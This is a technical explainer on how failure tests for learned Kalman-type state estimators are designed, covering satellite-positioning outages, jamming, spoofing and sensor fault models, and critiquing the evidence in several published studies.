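# Testing learned state estimators with sensor failures and adversarial inputs: how scenarios are built and what they can show

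## Learned state estimators and the parts of a failure test

A state estimator is a program that infers a system's state from noisy measurements over time. For a vehicle, the state usually means position, velocity and attitude (the direction in which the vehicle points), and the sensors have different weaknesses. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, give absolute position, but tunnels and dense buildings block their signals and jammers overpower them. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes, senses motion without any outside signal. With only an IMU, a program must add up small movements from a known starting point (dead reckoning), so errors accumulate. Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel (2019), in *AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning*, give the rule of thumb that a constant accelerometer error of size ε shifts the estimated position by about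 εt²/2 after t seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², roughly a thousandth of gravity, shifts it by 18 m after one minute.

The standard way to combine such sensors is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960. An extended version ran on the Apollo spacecraft's navigation computer. More recently, researchers have replaced part or all of the filter with neural networks. A learned state estimator has at least one part trained on data. Researchers who propose such estimators commonly call them "robust" or "fault-tolerant" and often support the claim by simulating a failure. They cut off the GNSS signal, add large errors to a few measurements, or compute the false measurements that would do the most harm. How much such a test supports the claim depends on how the ordinary filter handles good and bad measurements, and on which of that filter's protections the network has replaced.

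### Prediction and correction

The filter carries two things from one time step to the next: an estimate $\hat x$ of the state, and a covariance $P$, which describes how large the error of that estimate is likely to be. With a single unknown, the covariance is one number, the variance. Each step has two halves. The prediction moves the estimate forward with a model of the motion and enlarges the covariance, because motion adds uncertainty. The correction compares the prediction with a new measurement $z$ and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In a slightly lighter notation than that of Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, the prediction is

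$$\hat x_t^- = F\hat x_{t-1} + G u_t, \qquad P_t^- = F P_{t-1}F^\top + Q$$

and the correction is

$$\nu_t = z_t - H\hat x_t^-, \qquad S_t = H P_t^- H^\top + R, \qquad K_t = P_t^- H^\top S_t^{-1}$$

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_t^- + K_t\nu_t, \qquad P_t = (I - K_t H)P_t^-$$

$F$ is the motion model, $u$ is the sensed or commanded motion, which $G$ converts into a change of state, and $Q$ is the covariance of the process noise, the uncertainty that one step of motion adds. $H$ maps a state to the expected sensor reading, and $R$ is the covariance of the sensor's noise. The innovation $\nu$ is the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, and $S$ is its expected covariance if the models are right. The gain $K$ determines how much the innovation corrects the estimate. It is near zero when the sensor is poor compared with the prediction, and when the sensor is much better, the correction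 moves the estimate almost all the way to the measurement.

$S$ can also be used to build a gate, a rule that rejects a measurement whose innovation is improbably large. For example, the racing drone's filter in *MonoRace* (2026) uses its own position estimate and the covariance of that estimate to reject suspect camera-derived positions.

### A filter small enough to check by hand

Take a vehicle on a straight track. Its state is one number, its position in metres. An IMU supplies the distance covered in the last second, and one GNSS fix arrives per second, so $F$, $G$ and $H$ are all 1. The constants are these:

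| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement variance | $R$ | 4 m² (standard deviation 2 m) |
| Process variance per second | $Q$ | about 1.07 m² |
| Predicted variance | $P^-$ | 2.67 m² |
| Innovation variance | $S$ | 6.67 m² (standard deviation 2.58 m) |
| Gain | $K$ | 0.4 |
| Corrected variance | $P$ | 1.6 m² (standard deviation 1.26 m) |

These values repeat at every step, a condition engineers call the steady state. Motion raises the variance from 1.6 to 2.67, and adding the sensor's variance of 4 gives an innovation variance of 6.67. The gain is therefore 2.67 / 6.67 = 0.4, and the correction reduces the variance to 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.6. A filter that starts with a high variance of 100 m² approaches the steady state quickly. Its first four gains are 0.96, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.42.

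In an ordinary update, the last corrected estimate is 100.0 m and the IMU measures 10.0 m of forward motion, so the filter predicts 110.0 m. The next fix is 113.0 m, so the innovation is 3.0 m, or 1.16 standard deviations, which is not unusual. The filter adds 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2 m to the prediction, giving an estimate of 111.2 m. If the vehicle was actually at 111.0 m, the correction cut the error from 1.0 m to 0.2 m, even though the fix was 2.0 m off.

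Nothing in that update changed the variance. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) points out that the innovation is the only term in the equations that depends on the measurements. In a linear filter like this one, an engineer could compute every gain and covariance before the vehicle moves, so the covariance is only as accurate as the $Q$ and $R$ used to compute it. Suppose the standard deviation of the GNSS noise doubles to 4 m and nobody changes $R$. Each corrected error is 0.6 times the predicted error plus 0.4 times the error of the fix, so its variance $V$ settles where $V = 0.36(V + 1.07) + 0.16 \times 16$, which gives 4.6 m², but the filter still reports 1.6 m².

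### Where learning enters

Shlezinger and colleagues list five advantages of the classical filter, and two of them matter most when sensors fail. The filter computes its own uncertainty, which a gate needs. It also adapts to known changes without retraining. If a sensor is known to have failed, the program skips that sensor's correction and continues with the remaining equations.

When a network supplies only the noise covariances, the filter still computes $P$, $S$ and $K$. Brossard and colleagues built such a filter for cars. Besides IMU data, it uses a fictitious measurement that the car's sideways and upward velocities are zero. A network sets the covariance of that measurement from a recent window of IMU data, so it can loosen the assumption in bends, where cars slip sideways. But the training rewarded accurate positions, and Brossard and colleagues warn that the network's covariances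 may differ widely from the true statistics of the errors, in which case a gate built on them would be wrongly calibrated too.

In *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation*, Majewski and Żugaj (2026) give the network less direct control over the noise estimates. Their drone filter uses the older Sage-Husa scheme, which re-estimates the noise from the innovations, and the network sets only how fast new estimates replace old ones. In the example filter, the scheme would estimate $R$ from a single innovation as $\nu^2 - P^-$. An innovation of 3 m gives 9 − 2.67 = 6.33 m², but an innovation of 1 m gives −1.67 m², and a variance cannot be negative. Majewski and Żugaj therefore set a minimum for every variance and keep it within a fixed range around its nominal value. These limits hold for any network output, so they are a more reliable safeguard than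 training alone.

A network can also supply the motion model. The method in *Coordinate ascent neural Kalman-MLE for state estimation* (2025) learns the motion function, the measurement function and the noise covariances from data, then uses them in an ordinary nonlinear Kalman filter. In a related approach, common in pedestrian and drone navigation, the network learns a measurement of motion. In TLIO, the baseline in Gu and Zou's *Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry* (2026), a network turns a window of IMU data into a displacement with its own covariance, and the filter treats this as another sensor reading. The filter still runs the covariance recursion, but the standard correction assumes, as Gu and Zou note, that the measurement's error is uncorrelated with the prediction's. Because the prediction and the network use the same IMU, a failing accelerometer can push both in the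 same direction. The innovation then stays small, and a gate accepts the faulty measurement.

KalmanNet replaces the computed gain $K$ with one from a recurrent neural network, a network with internal memory. Revach and colleagues chose this design because $Q$ and $R$ are hard to know and the state estimate depends on them only through $K$. KalmanNet keeps the motion and measurement models, predicts as usual, forms the innovation, and multiplies it by the learned gain. The network's inputs are the differences between successive measurements, between the measurement and its prediction, between the last two corrected estimates, and between the last corrected estimate and its prediction. Taking differences removes the predictable part of each signal and leaves mostly noise, whose statistics the network has to learn. Training uses trajectories with known true states and penalises the squared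 error of the final state estimate, so it doesn't require the correct gain. The team tried two layouts. One has a single block of memory and needed about 500,000 parameters in one of their experiments. The other has three blocks that mirror $Q$, $P^-$ and $S$, and needed about 25,000.

KalmanNet no longer computes $P$ and $S$. The gain, a constant 0.4 in the example filter, can now change with every fix. This could help, since the network may learn to shrink the gain when a fix looks odd, but a false fix now affects the estimate through both the innovation and the gain applied to it. A gate also has no standard deviation with which to judge an innovation. In the classical filter, an innovation of 15 m is 5.8 standard deviations, but KalmanNet provides only the distance. Shlezinger and colleagues write that even a known change in the motion or the sensors is likely to require retraining, and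 Majewski and Żugaj report that purely data-driven baselines diverged on dynamics unlike their training data. Blind-KalmanNet, from *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026), learns the motion model together with the gain, so even its prediction depends on training.

Several groups have tried to restore the covariance. *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) proves a theorem that recovers it from the learned gain. For the example filter, the formula reduces to $P^- = KR/(1-K)$, and 0.4 × 4 / 0.6 gives the correct value of 2.67 m². The recovery needs a known $R$ and at least as many measurements as states, so it cannot work for a three-axis position fix feeding the fifteen-component error state that Gu and Zou use. It also assumes that the learned gain is optimal. If the network's gain drifts to 0.7, the formula gives a predicted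 variance of 9.33 m², even though nothing about the vehicle has changed.

*Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) updates the covariance with Joseph's formula, which holds for any gain. In one dimension it is $P = (1-K)^2P^- + K^2R$. With a gain of 0.7, the example filter should report 0.24 + 1.96 = 2.2 m², whereas the usual short formula would give too low a value, 0.8 m². Since $Q$ and $R$ are unknown in their setting, a second network learns the part of the formula that depends on them, so the resulting covariance is partly learned. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) keeps the analytical gain and covariance recursion and lets the networks make only bounded corrections to the gain and the noise covariances. This looks like the better choice for failure testing, because the bound limits how far an unfamiliar input can move the filter from its classical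 behaviour.

An end-to-end network does not use the equations at all. IONet and RoNIN, two systems that Gu and Zou describe, predict motion increments or velocities directly from IMU sequences and chain them into a path. Shlezinger and colleagues note that a generic network of this kind outputs only a state. Some designs also output an uncertainty, which is also learned. Such a network may have no innovation to test and no correction to skip. If it takes GNSS as an input and the signal is lost, the developer has to choose a value to replace the missing fix, and the network's response depends heavily on whether the training data contained such gaps.

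### The parts of a test scenario

Every failure test needs a known true motion to measure error against. In simulation, researchers generate that motion, and the equations they choose already favour some estimators over others. Mortada and colleagues simulated a point moving along a line at nearly constant speed, in runs of 150 steps, using the same motion equations that their classical filters use for prediction. Those filters therefore had a perfect motion model. Shlezinger and colleagues simulated a chaotic three-dimensional path, the Lorenz attractor, in time steps of 0.00001, but gave the filters only models with steps of 0.02 or longer, so the filters' motion models were imperfect. KalmanNet's mean squared error in that test was about a third of the extended Kalman filter's. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and correct models, the classical filter is optimal, so a learned gain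 can at best match it.

The next part of a failure test is the fault and its timeline, which specify the affected sensor, the kind and size of the error, when it starts, how long it lasts and whether it returns. Mortada and colleagues tested a disturbance that was present from the first step. Each measurement error came from one of two Gaussian distributions, with a 60 per cent chance of the wider one. They call the mixture heavy-tailed, but the wider distribution has a standard deviation only 1.25 times that of the mixture as a whole. A filter that copes with this disturbance has learned to handle uneven noise. The test does not measure how the filter would respond to a GNSS fix that suddenly jumps by 20 m, and it cannot show how an estimator recovers because the disturbance has no onset.

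The information an estimator receives is an easily overlooked part of a failure test. During an outage, a receiver may signal that it has lost its position or keep repeating the last fix, and these are quite different tests. Information about the noise matters as much. Mortada and colleagues gave one classical filter the true noise variance at every step and another only the long-run average. Their learned filter received neither, but it was trained on 1,000 runs with the same kind of noise. When the measurement noise variance was 10,000 times the process noise variance, the mean squared errors were about 0.040 for the fully informed filter, 0.063 for the learned filter and 0.079 for the filter given the average. Whether the learned filter appears better or worse than a classical one therefore depends on which comparison is reported.

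The score reduces a run to a number. Mean squared error is the most common score, and some authors, including Mortada and colleagues, also score whether the errors match the reported covariance. A score alone only ranks estimators. To pass or fail one, the test needs a criterion fixed beforehand, which even the top-ranked estimator may miss by a wide margin. For the example filter, the criterion might be an error below 5 m in 95 per cent of the seconds between the start of the fault and 30 seconds after its end, in at least 990 of 1,000 runs.

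### Random and chosen faults, robustness and fault tolerance

A random fault is drawn from a probability distribution, so testers can estimate from many runs how often the estimator copes with such faults. A chosen fault, or adversarial perturbation, is the change to the measurements that does the most harm within a stated limit, called the perturbation budget. Suppose the budget for the example filter is 2 m on each fix. If each fix independently moves 2 m forwards or backwards with equal probability, the root-mean-square extra error settles at 1 m. If an adversary always pushes the fixes forwards, the extra error climbs to 2 m and stays there.

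Random testing would soon find the bad pattern in a filter this small, since five pushes in the same direction already produce 1.84 m, and one in sixteen random sequences of five pushes has that form. The chance of finding it falls quickly with more sensors and a longer memory. A random test with no failures is therefore weak evidence of how the estimator would perform against an adversary, and a failure under a chosen fault does not necessarily mean that the estimator fails often in ordinary use.

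Robustness means keeping the error within a stated limit under a stated set of disturbances. The example filter with doubled GNSS noise has an error standard deviation of 2.1 m, so for Gaussian noise its error stays below 5 m about 98 per cent of the time. It is robust to that disturbance at that limit, even though its covariance is wrong. Fault tolerance means continuing to deliver a stated service while named components have failed. Testing with noisy fixes does not show what happens when the fixes stop. *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos, 2025) counts faults among the abrupt switches between modes of a system, where each mode has its own motion and measurement equations. This helps distinguish faults from added noise, because doubled noise leaves the example's $H$ at 1, while a dead receiver that still outputs numbers sets it to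 0.

A claim of fault tolerance therefore needs a fault hypothesis, which lists the faults the system is supposed to withstand and gives their size, number and duration. For the example filter, one entry might be that the GNSS receiver delivers nothing for up to 30 seconds, at most once in ten minutes, while the IMU works normally. The claim would not cover a second outage two minutes later, or an IMU fault during the first.

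## Testing the loss of satellite positioning

Researchers most often simulate an outage by recording a drive or flight with a working receiver and then deleting the position fixes from a chosen interval. They run the estimator on the remaining data. The reference system that supplies the true path keeps working, so they can measure the error throughout the gap. They can also move the gap along the recording, so an hour's drive could supply hundreds of trials, although most published tests use only a few.

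In a simulation, the tester switches off the simulated receiver instead. The tester has full control over the motion, but the simulated IMU has only the errors programmed into it, and leaving out constant errors makes the test much easier. With purely random accelerometer noise, the typical position error grows as the gap length to the power 1.5, so a gap four times as long gives 8 times the error, compared with 16 times for a constant accelerometer error.

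Shielding the antenna makes a real receiver lose its satellites, so the estimator gets whatever the receiver outputs as it loses and regains them. The vehicle's true path is then hard to measure, because the shield may also block the satellite signals used by the reference system. Jamming on a test range has the same problem and also needs official permission. *Robust GNSS Systems for Automated Mobility* (Mendes and Margreiter, 2025) describes how the German testing company IABG solves this problem. On its campus in Ottobrunn, a network of lidars (laser scanners) tracks the vehicle to within 2 cm without satellite signals. IABG can also record the signals and replay them in the laboratory with altered interference. Norway hosts a yearly open jamming test event on Andøya, which *Jammertest* (2026) describes as the world's largest of its kind.

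### How fast the error grows

When the satellite fixes stop, the filter has only its prediction. A constant accelerometer error $b$, called a bias, produces a velocity error of $bt$ after $t$ seconds. Over a gap of $T$ seconds, this adds up to a position error of $\tfrac12 bT^2$, which is Brossard and colleagues' rule of thumb. For a bias of 0.05 m/s², the position error is 0.1 m after 2 s, 22.5 m after 30 s and 90 m after 60 s.

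Other errors add to it. The filter enters the gap with some position error $e_0$ and some velocity error $\delta v_0$. It is also slightly wrong about which way is down. If it misjudges the vehicle's tilt by a small angle $\theta$, it mistakes a part of gravity, $g\theta$, for horizontal acceleration, and a gyroscope bias $\omega$ makes that tilt error grow steadily. When all of them point the same way, the error in one horizontal direction is roughly

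$$e(T) \approx e_0 + \delta v_0\,T + \tfrac12\,(b + g\theta)\,T^2 + \tfrac16\,g\,\omega\,T^3$$

A velocity error of 0.2 m/s adds 6 m of position error after 30 s. One degree of tilt acts like an accelerometer bias of 0.17 m/s² and adds 77 m over the same time. The gyroscope term starts small but eventually exceeds the others. *Wheel-GINS* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) lists a gyroscope bias of 200 degrees per hour for a cheap IMU chip. Left uncorrected, that bias would add 43 m after 30 s and 342 m after 60 s.

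The effect of a heading error depends on the route. If the estimator combines its heading with a measured speed, for example from wheel sensors, an error of one degree shifts the position estimate sideways by 1.7 per cent of the distance travelled, or 7.9 m for a car that covers 450 m in 30 s. A purely inertial estimator already has a velocity when the gap starts, so the same heading error adds no position error while the car holds its speed and direction. Once the car turns, the estimator adds the change of velocity in a slightly wrong direction. A right-angle turn at 15 m/s just after the last fix would produce about 11 m of error by the end of the 30 s. Testing a purely inertial estimator only with gaps on straight roads can therefore miss a heading error.

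IMU quality matters at least as much as the route. The table gives the accelerometer term alone, $\tfrac12 bT^2$, in metres:

| Accelerometer bias | 2 s | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 m/s² (navigation-grade IMU) | 0.0003 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 m/s² (cheap chip in *Wheel-GINS*) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 72 |
| 0.05 m/s² (the example above) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 90 | 360 |
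| 0.59 m/s² (60 thousandths of gravity) | 1.2 | 29 | 265 | 1,060 | 4,240 |

These figures assume that nothing corrects the bias. While satellite fixes arrive, many filters estimate the IMU's biases and subtract them, so only the remaining bias adds to the position error during an outage. An outage test therefore also measures how well the estimator estimated the biases beforehand.

### Which durations tell estimators apart

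A gap in satellite positioning can be used to rank two estimators only if it lasts long enough for their drift to exceed the error they had when it began. The example filter's position error has a standard deviation of 1.26 m after each fix. A leftover bias of 0.05 m/s² takes about 7 s to produce that much drift, and one of 0.01 m/s² takes about 16 s. At least one published drone test has used a gap of 2 s, in which the leftover bias would have to be 0.63 m/s² to produce 1.26 m of drift. Such a short gap can reveal an estimator that fails as soon as an input disappears, but it can't distinguish a poor inertial estimator from a good one.

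To keep its position error below 5 m for 30 s, an estimator that relies on a cheap IMU alone must reduce the remaining acceleration error, including the effect of tilt, to 0.011 m/s², even if it starts with no position or velocity error. At 60 s the requirement is four times stricter.

With another motion sensor on board, the test has to last longer. *Wheel-GINS* is a classical filter with no learned part, which makes it a useful yardstick. Wu and colleagues mounted an IMU on a wheel, so that its gyroscope measured the wheel's rotation and hence the vehicle's speed. They compared this system with a conventional one that had a body-mounted IMU and a separate speed measurement. On each of three vehicles they deleted fixes for 30, 60 and 120 s, with two gaps of each length. A much better IMU, combined with post-processed satellite data, supplied the true path. For the car, which averaged 6 m/s,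 the root-mean-square horizontal errors were:

| Gap | Wheel-mounted IMU | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 m | 0.09 m |
| 30 s | 0.38 m | 0.37 m |
| 60 s | 0.75 m | 0.92 m |
| 120 s | 1.37 m | 2.45 m |

On the car, the two systems showed no difference in error after 30 s, but after 120 s the conventional system's error was 1.8 times that of the wheel-mounted system. On a small robot, the errors already differed at 30 s, at 0.16 m and 0.32 m. The errors also grew much more slowly than expected from the accelerometer term. Doubling the length of the gap roughly doubled the wheel-mounted system's error, because measured speed has to be integrated only once to give position. Two minutes looks like a sensible minimum gap for such vehicles.

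Two gaps per setting is a small sample, though, and Wu and colleagues observed that the drift differed from place to place along the same recording. Deleting fixes is easy, so a tester could start a gap every few seconds and report the whole distribution of errors. Overlapping gaps aren't independent trials, but they would at least show whether the ranking depended on which two places were chosen.

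### The state of the filter when the gap starts

*Dual-Branch INS/GNSS Fusion with Inequality and Equality Constraints* (Levenhar and Klein, 2026) reports a larger outage test, on 29 recordings from four driving datasets. The method also has no learned model. One branch of the filter assumes zero sideways and vertical velocity, as Brossard and colleagues' filter does. The other keeps height, roll, pitch and speed within fixed bounds. The program then takes a weighted average of the two branches. Each trial gave the filter one minute of fixes and then 30 s with only the IMU and the constraints. Levenhar and Klein simulated the fixes by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 m to the true positions.

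Averaged over the four datasets, the root-mean-square position error during the outage was 113.64 m for a plain extended Kalman filter, 62.67 m with the no-sideways-motion assumption alone, and 60.39 m with the assumption and the bounds together. The bounds alone gave 117.98 m, slightly worse than the plain filter. In the Hong Kong recordings, combining the two gave a larger error than the assumption alone (33.01 m against 30.24 m). Nearly all of the horizontal benefit therefore came from the no-sideways-motion assumption, which is already widely used in car navigation.

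The plain filter's drift is surprisingly large for the equipment, some of which was far better than a phone-grade IMU. A likely reason is that the filter was already inaccurate before it lost any fixes. In the runs with every fix available, its velocity error averaged 6.95 m/s, and its roll and pitch errors averaged several degrees. A velocity error of that size, if it stayed constant for 30 s, would alone produce a root-mean-square position error of about 120 m. The test therefore mostly compares ways of limiting drift in a filter that is already inaccurate when the gap begins, and the ranking might change for a filter that is accurate at that point. Wu and colleagues' filters, which had fixes accurate to centimetres, come close to that case.

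Vertical error fell more clearly, from 4.94 m with the standard assumption to 3.75 m with both branches. But Levenhar and Klein set the bounds on height, roll and pitch separately for each recording, at twice the largest value in its ground truth. A vehicle on a new road has no ground truth from which to set them. A fairer test would fix the bounds beforehand, for example from a map or the steepest road in the region.

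The test description should state how long the estimator has fixes before the outage and how the vehicle moves during that time. Levenhar and Klein point out that a land vehicle's heading is barely observable to its filter when GNSS supplies only positions. Turns and changes of speed before the outage make the heading easier to estimate, but a minute of steady driving helps little.

### Learned substitutes for the missing fixes

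A learned estimator can try to replace the missing GPS fixes. *A brain-inspired information fusion method for enhancing robot GPS outages navigation* (Liu, Zhang and Ou, 2026) uses a network of units that send a pulse when their accumulated input passes a threshold. While GPS works, the network learns to predict the next change in GPS position from the last 200 sets of IMU readings. When GPS fails, the program adds the predicted changes to the last real fix and passes the result to a Kalman filter as if it were a new fix. The prediction errors accumulate, and a filter that gives these substitutes the same weight as real fixes will also understate its uncertainty.

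Liu and colleagues tested it on four gaps of 30 s each. Two were in a public recording of a drive through Turin. For the other two, they drove their own small vehicle in Hengqin, China, on open ground with at least seven satellites in view, and blocked the signals with a shielding device. The table gives the largest east and north errors in metres:

| Gap | IMU alone | Conventional recurrent network | New network |
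|---|---|---|---|
| Turin, first | 23.1 / 23.2 | 7.9 / 7.7 | 4.7 / 4.8 |
| Turin, second | 10.6 / 19.6 | 2.9 / 6.0 | 1.8 / 4.2 |
| Hengqin, first | 289.4 / 175.1 | 47.3 / 33.8 | 35.0 / 16.2 |
| Hengqin, second | 477.5 / 226.0 | 112.3 / 62.1 | 47.6 / 32.7 |

The new network had the smallest error in every case, and the other methods always ranked in the same order. This is decent evidence that it can extract more from IMU data than the alternatives tested. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. In Hengqin the network removed about 80 to 90 per cent of the drift, but its error was still tens of metres, whereas in Turin its error stayed within 5 m on each axis. The second Hengqin gap fell in a stretch with sharp changes of direction, and every method did worse there than in the first.

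The IMU-only figures from Hengqin are also suspect. Liu and colleagues give the accelerometer's typical bias as 0.06 g, which would cause a position error of 265 m in 30 s if left uncorrected. The measured error of 289 m is about what one would expect if the filter had removed hardly any of that bias. Yet their Kalman filter estimates the accelerometer biases, and a working version should have reduced them before the gap. Any improvement over this baseline is therefore partly due to the baseline's poor performance.

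The reference path is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues produced it by combining satellite fixes with inertial data, but they do not explain how it stayed accurate while the shield blocked the signals. If the shield also covered the reference antenna, the "true" path during the gap was itself estimated by dead reckoning, and the Hengqin errors are differences between drifting estimates. An independent reference, such as IABG's lidar network, avoids this problem. The Turin results don't depend on the shield, so they are stronger evidence even though the outages were artificial.

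Cohen and Klein (2026), in *BLENDS*, tested a learned program on drone flights over a desert crater in Israel. They put one 10 s gap at a random point in each of two test flights, which together lasted 4.8 minutes. BLENDS is a smoother, a program that runs after the flight and uses measurements from both before and after each moment. With a position fix at both ends of a gap of length $T$, a constant accelerometer error $b$ can shift the estimated position by at most $bT^2/8$, at the middle of the gap. For 10 s and 0.05 m/s², that is 0.6 m, compared with 2.5 m for a program that works forwards without the fix at the end.

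BLENDS reduced the root-mean-square position error from 5.29 m to 4.41 m on one flight and from 3.16 m to 2.35 m on the other, relative to an ordinary extended Kalman filter. These scores appear to cover the whole flights, of which the gaps made up about 7 per cent. Two classical smoothers, which also used the fixes after the gap, changed the error by less than 3 per cent. Bridging the gap can therefore have contributed little to the score. Cohen and Klein explain that their network also learned to correct a systematic difference between ordinary GNSS positions and the more accurate reference. This correction is useful, but it would help just as much on a flight without an outage. Scoring only the 10 s of the gap, or repeating the runs with all fixes present, would isolate the effect of the outage. Because the method needs later fixes, the result cannot support a claim about steering a drone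 while GNSS is missing.

### Fixes that fade, freeze or return wrong

Deleting fixes simulates an unusually clean failure, in which the fixes are good until they stop and the program can detect that they are missing. Jamming can also leave the receiver delivering inaccurate fixes. Satellite signals are so weak at the ground that they lie below the receiver's own noise. Mendes and Margreiter explain that during jamming the receiver's automatic gain control reacts mainly to the interference, which leaves less resolution for digitising the satellite signals. In their tests the signal-to-noise measure fell by 10 to 15 decibels, enough for less robust receivers to lose track of the signals. A one-microwatt jammer also caused position errors of 6 to 8 m while the receiver was still delivering fixes.

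In the example filter, a fix that is 7 m off gives an innovation of 2.7 standard deviations if the prediction is correct. The fix passes a gate set at three standard deviations and moves the estimate by 2.8 m. Such errors can do more harm in a filter that also estimates velocity. If the position error builds up to 7 m over ten seconds and the filter treats this as motion, its velocity estimate may be off by 0.7 m/s when the outage begins. That adds 21 m of position error over the next 30 s, about as much as the accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s². Deleting the fixes at the same moment, without degrading them first, would not cause this velocity error. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes jamming as a source of larger random errors, so a simulated onset could raise the noise of the fixes step by step before removing them.

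An estimator can fail far more badly when the outage is not flagged. Suppose the example vehicle travels at 10 m/s and its receiver keeps repeating the last fix. Each second the filter predicts 10 m of motion and then moves 40 per cent of the way back towards the frozen position. The estimate soon stops 15 m beyond that position, and after 30 s the vehicle is 285 m ahead of the estimate. If the program had skipped the corrections, an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² would have caused an error of only 22.5 m in the same time. A gate would help here, since the first repeated fix already lies 3.9 standard deviations from the prediction. A learned gain without a gate would have to be trained to detect the repeated fixes.

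Some systems switch away from the satellite receiver automatically. In *OPsCV*, Xavier, Shiguemori and Maximo present a drone estimator that switches from GNSS to a mixture of learned inertial motion and matching against overhead images as the signal quality falls. Testing such a system by deleting the GNSS data would not test the decision to switch, which is one of the things most likely to go wrong.

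The run also needs to continue past the end of the outage to show whether the filter accepts the returning fixes. If the example filter has drifted by 22.5 m during a 30 s gap, the first correct fix lies about 3.7 standard deviations from its prediction, even allowing for the variance added during the gap. A three-standard-deviation gate would reject that fix, even though it could correct the estimate. A more realistic run would bring the fixes back late, noisy or offset for some seconds before they settle.

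Mendes and Margreiter report that their combination of a multi-frequency receiver, an IMU and lidar kept its error below 2 m in all scenarios, including complete outages of up to 20 s. The independent reference makes this a stronger test than most. However, the vehicle's own lidar could still measure its surroundings, so this was not a test of dead reckoning.

### Outages in the field

Real interference often lasts far longer than any of these gaps. GPS World's *GNSS Disruption at Sea Level* (2025) reports that a fixed sensor on the Polish coast detected 84 hours of interference in about six months. October 2024 alone had six major jamming events totalling 29 hours, an average of nearly five hours each. The sensor ran from 2 June to 28 November 2024, according to GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *Report on GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea* (2025), so interference was present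 about 2 per cent of the time. *Effects of prolonged GNSS jamming on a continuously operating monitoring station*, a 2025 study from Finland by Saajasto, Bhuiyan and colleagues, also reports that jamming can last several hours.

Aviation data cover more of the world. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses recorded aircraft data instead of voluntary reports. It reports 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. In a separate sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An aircraft remains without GPS until its receiver recovers, even if it has already left the jammed area.

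These figures show what a 30 s gap can reasonably represent, though they do not give a distribution of outage lengths from which a tester could draw at random. A car at 15 m/s covers 450 m in 30 s, the length of a moderate tunnel. The gap may also represent a brief encounter with a small jammer. Mendes and Margreiter cite a European project that recorded more than 450,000 interference events, most of them from the "privacy" jammers that some lorry drivers carry to avoid tracking. A 30 s gap does not represent regional jamming that lasts for hours. No cheap IMU can bridge such an outage alone, so a system said to tolerate it needs another source of absolute position, such as a map and a camera, and the test has to include the failures of that source.

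An estimator may still receive a position during a long outage, because false satellite signals can replace the genuine ones. EASA, the European aviation regulator, revised its safety bulletin in July 2026 because jamming and spoofing (the transmission of false satellite signals) were becoming more severe and more sophisticated. In the summer after the first study, GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University moved their sensor from the coast to a ship near the Kaliningrad border. All the major episodes they recorded there combined false GPS signals with jamming of the other satellite systems. To reproduce that pattern, a tester would have to remove the other systems' signals and give the estimator a steady but wrong GPS position.

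## Testing noise spikes and other sensor faults

A faulty sensor often keeps producing readings. To test how an estimator handles them, researchers take healthy measurements, simulated or recorded, and alter them by a formula before the estimator receives them. In *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe most sensor faults on a small drone with one equation, $z_t = k_t y_t + d_t$, where $y_t$ is the healthy reading and $z_t$ is the altered one. A gain $k$ other than 1 gives a scale error, a constant $d$ gives a bias, and a changing $d$ gives a drift. Delays and saturation need separate formulas.

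| Fault | Formula | Possible cause | What the test must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | noise drawn from $(1-\epsilon)N(0,R)+\epsilon N(0,c^2R)$ | reflected signal, corrupted message | share of spikes $\epsilon$, width $c$ |
| Raised variance | noise drawn from $N(0,\lambda R)$ | jamming, worn sensor | factor $\lambda$, start, duration |
| Constant bias | $z_t=y_t+b$ | temperature, poor calibration | size and sign of $b$, start, duration |
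| Random-walk drift | $z_t=y_t+d_t$, $d_t=d_{t-1}+w_t$, $w_t\sim N(0,q)$ | slow warming, ageing | step variance $q$, duration |
| Scale error | $z_t=k\,y_t$ | wrong tyre radius for a wheel sensor | $k$, range of motion |
| Frozen output | $z_t=z_{t_0}$ | stalled sensor software | start, duration, whether the time stamp advances |
| Saturation | $z_t=\max(-m,\min(m,y_t))$ | shock beyond the sensor's range | limit $m$, size of the true motion |
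| Delay | $z_t=y_{t-\tau}$ | overloaded processor or data link | $\tau$, whether the time stamp reveals it |
| Vibration | $z_t=y_t+A\sin(2\pi ft+\varphi)$ | motors, rough road | amplitude $A$, frequency $f$, sampling rate |

Some of these faults are hard to tell apart in a badly chosen test. If the example vehicle travels at a steady 10 m/s, fixes that arrive half a second late look like fixes with a constant bias of 5 m backwards. The two faults differ only when the vehicle changes speed. Vibration can also look like a bias, because an accelerometer sampled 100 times a second reads a 100 Hz vibration at the same point in every cycle and so records a constant value.

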